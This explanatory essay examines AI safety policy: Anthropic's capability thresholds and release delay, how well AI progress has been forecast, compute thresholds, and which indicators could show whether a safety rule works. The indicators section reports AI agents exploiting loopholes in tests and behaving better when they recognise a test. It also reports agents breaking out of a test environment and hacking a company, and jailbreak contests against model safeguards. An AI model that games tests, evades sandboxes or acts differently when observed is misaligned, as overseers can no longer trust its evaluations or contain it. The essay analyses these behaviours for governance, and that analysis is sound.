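Anthropic published a capability forecast along with its goals. In February 2026, the company considered it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons, energy and AI "as soon as early 2027". It expected to have met most of the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) by then.

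A forecast that something is merely "plausible" can hardly be proved wrong, like the California Legislature's undated warning about smaller companies' models. The matching threshold in the policy is more precise, but it has changed since February. At first, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under the July version, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

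*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

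In August Anthropic had reported that progress had sped up by less than the threshold factor of two. METR saw the full version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, close enough to the threshold that a small measurement error could change the conclusion. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

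The February forecast therefore looks about right, or slightly too late, but outsiders can't grade it properly because the definition changed in the meantime and Anthropic kept some of the evidence for its November decision confidential. That evidence included forecasts for future models, which Anthropic withheld to avoid helping competitors. It is sensible for a safety rule to let a company act on a forecast, since a company that waits for clear results may act too late, but outsiders can then check the decision only as well as they can check the forecast.

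The decision also came before Anthropic had finished the safeguards it had planned for this threshold. One was to keep central records of all its important AI development and have AI search them for sabotage and security threats. The target date for this was 1 January 2027. Under older versions of the policy, reaching a threshold without the required safeguards would have implied a pause. In November the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

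### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable systems. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the delay gave researchers six more weeks, and Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

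In February, Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier AI company would slow development on its own "by a significant amount" because of this kind of policy. Anthropic's delay doesn't clearly refute him, because he never defined "significant" and the company had postponed the release and internal use of models, not their development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants the industry to slow down.

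Still, the company gave up revenue for safety nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which counts against the fear that it would never hold back a model again. The company itself chose the standard, the length of the delay and who would decide when to end it. The January date is for a review, with no published test for the classifiers to pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing for investors as saying that it will not slow the frontier on its own, so a longer delay may depend on what its rivals do.

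### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The Future of Life Institute's panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework now lets the company adjust its safety requirements in response to what competitors do. Earlier versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included commitments to pause, but the panel concluded that the company had effectively voided them.

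The panel gave OpenAI's framework a C-plus and Google DeepMind's a C. It criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisory group, and for finishing some outside tests of a model only after employees had been using it widely. It was unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without top executives' agreement, but the company had extended its framework to cover manipulation, models with harmful goals and the use of models inside the company.

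These grades measure the quality of the frameworks, not how often either company met its dates. Google DeepMind's aim of fully implementing its first framework by early 2025 would be hard to grade without a definition of "fully".

OpenAI has made at least one clearer promise. In July 2023 it set up a team to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, and pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. The deadline falls in July 2027, so a review set only for that date would come too late, more than three years after OpenAI disbanded the team.

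By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would want rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None had specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

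## Can AI be predicted well enough for a rule to depend on it?

In February 2026, Anthropic thought AI might dramatically speed up research by early 2027. That date now looks about right or slightly late. Most other forecasters whose AI predictions can now be checked expected slower progress than actually occurred. A safety rule that relied on their dates would have imposed its duties too late.

### Tournaments and surveys

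The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament that the institute held in 2022. It asked 169 people about threats to humanity and related developments. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On four tests of AI, both groups had given a low probability to what actually happened:

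| Result by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four surprises were in the same direction. A single surprise would mean little, because events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH.

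The forecasters overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A legislature therefore can't correct its forecasts by assuming that new technology always arrives earlier than predicted.

The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen, which suits such a formula.

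The institute now runs a standing panel on AI, called LEAP. Its second round of questions, in August and September 2025, involved 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one.

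An early success doesn't prove that 60 percent was too low, but other forecasts of the same kind were clearly too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd, a LEAP panel member who was more optimistic than most of the panel about other tests, had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

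Todd also scored several of the panel's other forecasts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had predicted a best score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

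Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, scored the forecasts informally and chose which ones to discuss. But the panel's predictions had numbers and dates, so readers can check them, and the errors are too large to be explained entirely by Todd's choice of examples.

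### Extending a trend

A legislature could extend a measured trend instead of asking people for predictions. The best-known trend comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

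According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year at the older pace and tenfold at the newer one.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from there would have given a forecast of about seven hours by November 2026, but METR now reports up to 27 hours. The trend would have reached 27 hours around the end of 2027, so the forecast would have been about a year late. The comparison is rough because METR has since added harder tasks.

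Forecasters can also overcorrect. In early 2026, about a month after making forecasts for the end of the year, a METR researcher wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The best model could then do five-hour tasks, and the old trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. The researcher now thought that estimate was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours. With less than a month of the year left, the published figure is 27 hours, much closer to the old trend.

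There is good reason to expect more breaks in the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If so, the pace depends partly on how capable the models already are, and forecasts that extend past progress in a straight line may keep being too low.

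### What the trend measures

METR also warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because of the cost. To find out how hard a task is, METR pays skilled people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. As of January 2026, METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

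ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. For a rule with a threshold of, say, 40 hours, an error that large would shift the date when AI reaches the threshold by about four months at the current pace, which is less than most of the forecasting errors above.

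The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For the models, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons may double quickly in some periods partly because the models are on an easy stretch of the scale.

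More fundamentally, the tasks may not resemble the work that people care about. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

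Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures from inside AI companies, using the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Horizons estimated from the models' general test scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure was growing more slowly than the extrapolations.

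AI agents have improved at real work, however. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete actual freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about how far AI is from doing a whole job, but an estimate from even a year ago is probably out of date.

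### Predicting harm

A safety rule also depends on how much damage the new abilities will do, and nobody has a comparable record of scored forecasts for that. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study in which 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters estimated that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had expected AI to cross one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

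The institute could score the part about the threshold because someone could test a model. The part about epidemics is much harder to score. Suppose AI tripled the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The next year would still most likely pass without an epidemic, whichever figure was right.

Researchers compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 answered short-term questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so participants' short-term records give little reason to prefer one estimate of the danger over another. This doesn't show that accurate forecasters are bad at predicting harm, since the long-term questions have no answers yet.

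Faster progress in AI capabilities has not always led to faster effects on society. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. Yet many of them had badly underestimated what the models could do. Whether a capability leads to harm depends on who gets access to it, what they want and what safeguards they meet, and each of these makes the harm harder to predict.

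An effect prediction is harder still because it is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if something else does. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, so a legislature could cheaply get many good predictions of AI test scores or incident counts. But Alexander lists whether they are also good at conditional questions as an unsolved problem. Even a forecasting method that is reliable on average may fail on the subjects that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million answered questions, which found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

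### When a threshold stops tracking the danger

A rule can depend on a forecast without stating it. If lawmakers regulate something easy to measure because it currently goes along with a danger, they are predicting that the two will continue to occur together. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, describes several laws for which this prediction turned out to be wrong.

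In 1991 the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which rivals might use to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers abroad soon caught up, and the government raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, until it was more than 400 times the original. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

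Frequent updates helped only while speed was the right measure. After that, officials needed to notice that the measure had failed, and a schedule for raising the number would not have prompted them to.

In 1992, Congress made a more specific prediction, that digital tape recorders would become common in American homes. It wrote a detailed law requiring their makers to pay royalties on equipment for copying music. The law's definition of a digital recording excluded anything stored on a computer hard drive. The recorders never caught on, and the law was obsolete within six years because people copied music with computers instead. A court ruled that an early MP3 player was exempt.

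Computing-power thresholds like the EU's and California's could fail in both of these ways. As chips get cheaper, more models exceed the thresholds, including ones well behind the frontier. Developers can also build dangerous models below the thresholds as training methods improve. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a system to recognise images at a given accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that developers have a reason to use less computing power even without regulation, because they pay for it.

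Computing power is still useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can test the model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends using a compute threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, and including a way to update it. If the threshold is a little out of date, officials then waste some time on harmless models or overlook some dangerous ones, but what a developer has to do doesn't depend on the number alone.

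Basing rules on a test of ability instead of computing power would not solve the problem. METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known test's automatic checks. A law that used that test as a measure of useful programming would have relied on an overestimate of the models' ability.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests stating a rule's purpose in its text and regularly checking whether the measure still serves that purpose. A prediction with a date would give the reviewer something more definite to check. If US officials had written down in 1991 how many foreign companies they expected to be selling machines above the limit by 1995, they might have seen sooner that the limit was out of date.

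### Depending on a forecast or learning from it

The same wrong forecast can ruin one rule and improve another. Suppose that in March 2025 legislators wanted AI developers to tighten security before their models could do software tasks that take a person eight hours. The best models could then do tasks of about one hour, so eight hours was three doublings away. Assuming the length doubled every seven months, the legislators set the duty to start in December 2026. Judging by METR's latest figures, models probably passed eight hours by about May 2026, so the duty would have started at least half a year late.

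Suppose the law had instead said that the duty would start when a model passed eight hours, recorded December 2026 as the expected date, and required a review if the forecast was wrong by more than three months. The duty would have started on time. Officials would have learned from the review that the trend they were using was too slow, and they could have brought forward other work that relied on it, such as hiring testers or preparing for the next threshold.

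The second law works only if someone can measure the eight hours, and METR's warning makes it less certain that later thresholds can be measured. The law also still relies partly on forecasts, because safeguards take time to build. If better security takes 18 months to install and the duty to install it starts only when a model becomes dangerous, the security will arrive 18 months late. At the current pace, horizons would grow 32-fold in that time. Legislators could add a safety buffer, as Anthropic's first policy did, but they would need a forecast to decide its size.

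Rule-makers could also start the duty on a fixed date or when a model passes the threshold, whichever comes first. The threshold would protect the public if AI advanced faster than expected. If progress were slower, companies would pay for some security before they needed it, but a review could then postpone the next step. When the danger is serious, that early expense is usually better than starting late.

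One wrong forecast may be bad luck. Suppose a regulator publishes ten forecasts, each with a range it thinks has an 80 percent chance of containing the result. It should expect about two misses. If the results were independent, five or more misses would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. But AI forecasts tend to miss together, because they rely on the same view of how fast the field is moving, so five misses might reflect little more than one mistake. The regulator would still learn from the misses if they were all in the same direction, as they were for the four AI results in the 2022 tournament.

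A regulator would learn sooner from short-term questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of which kinds of forecasters turn out to be right. LEAP has begun to repeat some questions to its panel. In June 2026 it published the first updates to a question from its opening round a year earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A regulator that repeated its questions could correct a forecast before its date arrived, as long as it kept the original for the reviewer.

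## Can anyone tell whether a rule against rare disasters worked?

Testing new models can show a regulator within months that its forecast of AI abilities was wrong, but the regulator may never find out whether a rule prevented a disaster. Most years would pass without a disaster even if there were no rule, so a year without one doesn't show that the rule worked. How long a reviewer has to wait for an answer depends mainly on how often the harm occurs.

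### How long does the reviewer have to wait?

Suppose serious incidents occur twice a year on average, and legislators predict that a new rule will halve that rate. For simplicity, assume also that the reviewer knows the old rate exactly and that incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, so the counts vary by chance according to a Poisson distribution. The reviewer applies the usual 5 percent standard for ruling out luck.

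Ten years without the rule would bring 20 incidents on average. Chance alone would produce 12 or fewer 3.9 percent of the time and 13 or fewer 6.6 percent of the time, so the pass mark is 12. If the rule halves the rate as predicted, the average falls to 10, and the reviewer has about a 79 percent chance of seeing 12 or fewer incidents and detecting that the rule worked. After five years the chance of detecting it is only 44 percent.

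The ten years matter only because it takes that long to reach 20 expected incidents. An event that happens 200 times a year reaches 20 in about five weeks, while a disaster with a 1 percent yearly chance takes 2,000 years. Smaller effects take more incidents to detect. Detecting a cut of one-fifth takes about 145 expected incidents, while detecting the effect of a rule that stopped every incident would take only three.

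| Average rate without the rule | Time to detect a cut of one-fifth | Time to detect a halving | Time to detect complete prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 a year | 9 months | 5 weeks | Under a week |
| 2 a year | 72 years | 10 years | 18 months |
| 1 a century | Over 14,000 years | 2,000 years | 300 years |

Real reviews would take longer. If the reviewer has to estimate the old rate from past records, detecting a fall from two incidents a year to one takes about 18 years of records from before the rule and 18 from after it. The rate would also have to stay steady apart from the rule's effect. That is unlikely for AI, because more people use it every year and new models come out every few months.

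The last column of the table comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If n years pass without an event, we can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. Ten years without a disaster therefore rule out only rates above about three per decade, which is higher than anyone was claiming.

Years without a disaster are very weak evidence that a rule works. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that a rule has cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and that it has done nothing. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 95 percent if the rule works and 90 percent if it doesn't, so ten such years should raise the legislator's confidence that it works from 50 percent to only about 51. A disaster in the first year should lower that confidence from 50 percent to only about 33, because half the risk would remain even if the rule worked.

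### Do near misses predict accidents?

Regulators of airlines and nuclear plants have the same problem, so they also watch leading indicators. The evidence is mixed on whether near misses, the obvious choice, track disasters.

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) reports only 15 accidents with passenger deaths in the 44.7 million domestic flights made by long-established national US carriers between 1987 and 1996. A passenger's risk of dying on a USAir flight was five times the risk on the other carriers. But even if all the carriers had been equally safe, there was about an 11 percent chance that one of them would have had a share of the losses as large as USAir's. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'.

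Incidents and non-fatal accidents are much more common than deaths, but counting them would not have helped a regulator identify the airlines most likely to have passenger deaths. Airlines with more of these events had slightly lower death rates. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents alone and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated.) With so few airlines and deaths, this is weak evidence that incidents make flying safer, and careful airlines may simply report more of them.

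Other researchers got similar results. *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a review of the research for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a 1988 study that found no relationship between airlines' incident rates and their accident rates. A 1990 FAA analysis found that near collisions in the air rose with airport traffic, but found no statistically significant link to actual collisions.

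On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come close to each other there. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but didn't analyse it adequately or act in time. The NTSB's chair told Congress that some pilots and controllers had reported close calls on the approach to the same runway (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA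 Midair Collision*).

These findings are compatible because a national count of near misses mixes many kinds of event, most of which would never lead to a crash. The Washington encounters were all of one kind, and with only slightly worse luck they could have become the accident people feared. The 85 closest encounters happened at a rate of about 26 a year, often enough for a reviewer to detect a halving of that rate in about nine months. Still, investigators looked at this airport because of the crash, and some airports with similar records may never have one.

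An indicator can also give too many warnings. Homendy cites an estimate that 81 to 87 percent of the automatic alerts warning controllers of a possible collision are nuisances, which may make controllers respond less well to real ones.

Nuclear regulators deal with this by weighting each event. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts calculate how close each equipment failure or shutdown brought a plant to damaging its reactor core. They count faulty equipment as a "precursor" if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors in ten years. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 percent of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much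 risk as each of the others, so a rule that prevented 30 ordinary precursors could have reduced risk less than a rule that prevented one of those power losses.

Hunter treats the lack of a rising trend as a sign that the industry's safety work and the regulator's oversight are effective. The data don't justify that conclusion, because a moderate rise could easily go unnoticed with seven or eight precursors a year, and a flat trend doesn't show what would have happened under weaker oversight.

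Engineers can assign these weights because they know which failures, in which order, would damage a reactor core. Nobody knows in comparable detail how an AI catastrophe would happen. Analysts could perhaps list the steps someone would take to steal an AI model's parameters, since break-ins are familiar. They could say much less about how an AI system would escape human control.

### Which events could serve as indicators for AI?

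**Reported incidents** are the easiest to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 for 2025, up from 233 the year before, from a database whose editors check each submission. The OECD's automated monitor averaged 326 a month in early 2026, roughly ten times the database's 2025 rate, because the two sources collect incidents differently. A prediction would therefore have to name its source. It would also have to give the date of the count, because the smaller database's editors keep adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes.

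A successful rule could make this indicator look worse. Suppose the invented reporting rule works, so that developers report 80 percent of incidents instead of 30 percent, and the true number of incidents falls from 100 to 60. The state would receive 48 reports instead of 30. Anyone who looked only at the reports would think incidents had risen by 60 percent, when they had fallen by 40 percent.

A reviewer could correct for this by comparing two lists. Suppose developers reported 40 incidents and journalists found 30, including 20 that developers had also reported. Developers then reported two-thirds of the incidents journalists found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 60 in total. This estimate would be too low if dramatic incidents were more likely to appear on both lists, which seems likely. The reviewer would also need to divide the number of incidents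 by how much people used AI, because twice as many incidents with four times the use would be an improvement.

**Time to fix a flaw** measures how long a developer takes to fix a reported flaw. It depends less on how many flaws people find, but it is easy to distort. A company that fixes nine trivial flaws in two days each and never fixes the tenth has an average repair time of two days if it counts only finished repairs. The share of serious flaws still open after 30 days would be a better measure. A developer can also block the exact wording of a jailbreak and count the flaw as fixed while a slight variation still works, so someone other than the developer should test the repair.

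**The success rate of outside testers** measures the danger more directly, because the testers do what an attacker would do. Gray Swan, a security startup, runs public contests to break AI models' safeguards. In spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded (Gray Swan 2025). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a November 2026 contest in which participants succeeded in 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts on 26 models.

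The models, targets and testers were all different, so this apparent modest improvement may not mean that models became safer. In November the testers made more than 1,200 attempts each on average. If every attempt had had a 2.8 percent chance of success, nearly everyone who tried that often would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 testers did. Some probably gave up early, but skill must explain much of the difference, so a larger prize that attracted better testers could raise the success rate without any model becoming less safe.

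A low success rate per attempt can also leave a high chance that repeated attempts will succeed. The hardest model to break in November was broken in 0.3 percent of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made a thousand would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For a danger where one success is enough, reviewers should ask how long a skilled team needs to break a model, as well as how often an average attempt works.

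**Cheating rates** measure how often an AI agent exploits a loophole instead of doing its task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and published the results in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). If a model cheats in 4 percent of runs, 500 runs would produce the 20 expected cases needed to detect a halving of the rate, so a laboratory could test each new model this way without waiting years.

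It is harder to tell whether cheating on a test is related to catastrophe. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the claim that it is, and some evidence supports this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, which was both cheating and a serious incident. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But no AI catastrophe is on record, so nobody can repeat Barnett and Wang's check to see whether the models that cheat most are the ones that cause disasters.

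Measured cheating rates also depend on who audits the logs and how. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful attempts. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts at hacking tasks by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful attempts when models had no instruction against it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls its figures lower-bound estimates because its automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, says its figures reflect what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model. A better detector would therefore make models appear to cheat more than before, unless the reviewer also ran it on the old logs.

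Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a few days and used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a falling cheating rate could mean that models are becoming more honest or only that they are getting better at spotting tests. Reviewers could run each test with and without such a sentence and report the difference, or check a sample of real work.

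Of these four, the testers' success rate seems most clearly connected to a specific disaster, because someone who wants a well-guarded model's help making a weapon has to get past the same safeguards. It doesn't measure the risk from attackers who use a different model.

### What would have happened without the rule?

Even with a good indicator, the reviewer has to separate the rule's effect from everything else that changed. Economists usually do this with a comparison group, but frontier AI has few suitable ones.

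A legislature could create a comparison group by making the rule start earlier for some developers than for others. Suppose a lottery picks two of five developers to start a year early. There are ten possible pairs, so if the rule had no effect, the early pair would still have the best two results one time in ten. Even that outcome couldn't meet the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. With three early starters among six developers, there are 20 possible groups, and the early group would only just meet the standard if it had the best three results. The late starters would probably begin preparing at once, which would shrink the difference between the groups, and the public would have a year's less protection from them.

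Staggering can work better inside a company. A developer could switch on a new safeguard for a random half of its customer accounts, with thousands of accounts in each half, and compare the two halves a month later. That would measure the safeguard's effect well, but not the law's, because the developer might have introduced the safeguard without the law.

A reviewer could also compare companies just above and just below a law's threshold, as researchers did with American water suppliers. But perhaps only one or two companies are near California's $500 million revenue threshold, and they could hold down their reported revenue to stay under it. Even a clear result would describe mid-sized companies, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn many times as much. The EU's computing-power threshold may eventually have dozens of models on either side, which would make the comparison more reliable, but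 by then the models near the threshold will be far behind the frontier.

Comparing places with and without a rule has the opposite problem, because the same models are on sale nearly everywhere. Suppose a European rule leads a developer to retrain its model, and testers' success rate falls from 6 percent to 3. If the developer also sells the retrained model in the United States, the rate falls there too, and a comparison of Europe with America would show no effect even though the rule halved the rate in both. Harm can also cross borders, since an epidemic that someone starts with an unregulated model would kill people in countries with strict rules too. The method suits local effects, such as how quickly companies report incidents to a particular government, unless they adopt one procedure for every country.

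Without a comparison group, a reviewer can still look at how companies made their decisions. Karnofsky did this when crediting Anthropic's policy with better defences against jailbreaks. Budgets and internal plans from before a law took effect could provide similar evidence. A legislature could also ask developers in advance which safeguards they would build without the law, but a company that opposed the law would have a reason to promise a lot.

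### Scoring a forecast that gives a probability

The reviewer can rarely measure what would have happened without the rule, so it helps to know whose estimates to trust. If people state their predictions as probabilities, the reviewer can grade them with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

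Suppose the sponsor of the invented reporting rule gives a 90 percent chance that developers will reach the target in 2028, and a critic gives 40 percent. If they reach it, the sponsor scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and the critic scores (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. If they miss, the sponsor scores 0.81 and the critic 0.16. Someone who said 50 percent would score 0.25 either way. Squaring the differences penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

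One result could be luck, so the reviewer should average the scores over many questions. Averaging works for test results and reporting rates, but hardly at all for disasters. If the sponsor put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the critic put it at 1 percent, the sponsor would score better in every year without a catastrophe, even if the critic was right. After ten such years, their average scores would differ by about 0.0001.

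## Would written predictions be distorted or used against good rules?

A reviewer can score a forecast fairly only if the forecaster wrote down what they really expected, but most people involved in an AI safety rule would have a reason to misstate their expectations.

### Officials and legislators

An official who drafts a rule usually wants it adopted, and so is tempted to promise large benefits and small costs. Much of the evidence on this comes from public works. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the predicted and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs were higher than predicted in 86 percent of them, and the average overrun was 28 percent. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) assembled data on 2,062 projects in 104 countries. On average, railways cost 40 percent more than predicted and attracted 34 percent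 fewer passengers. Suppose planners expected a line to cost 100 and bring benefits worth 150. With average errors, it would cost 140 and bring benefits worth 99, so a line that looked well worth building would cost more than it was worth.

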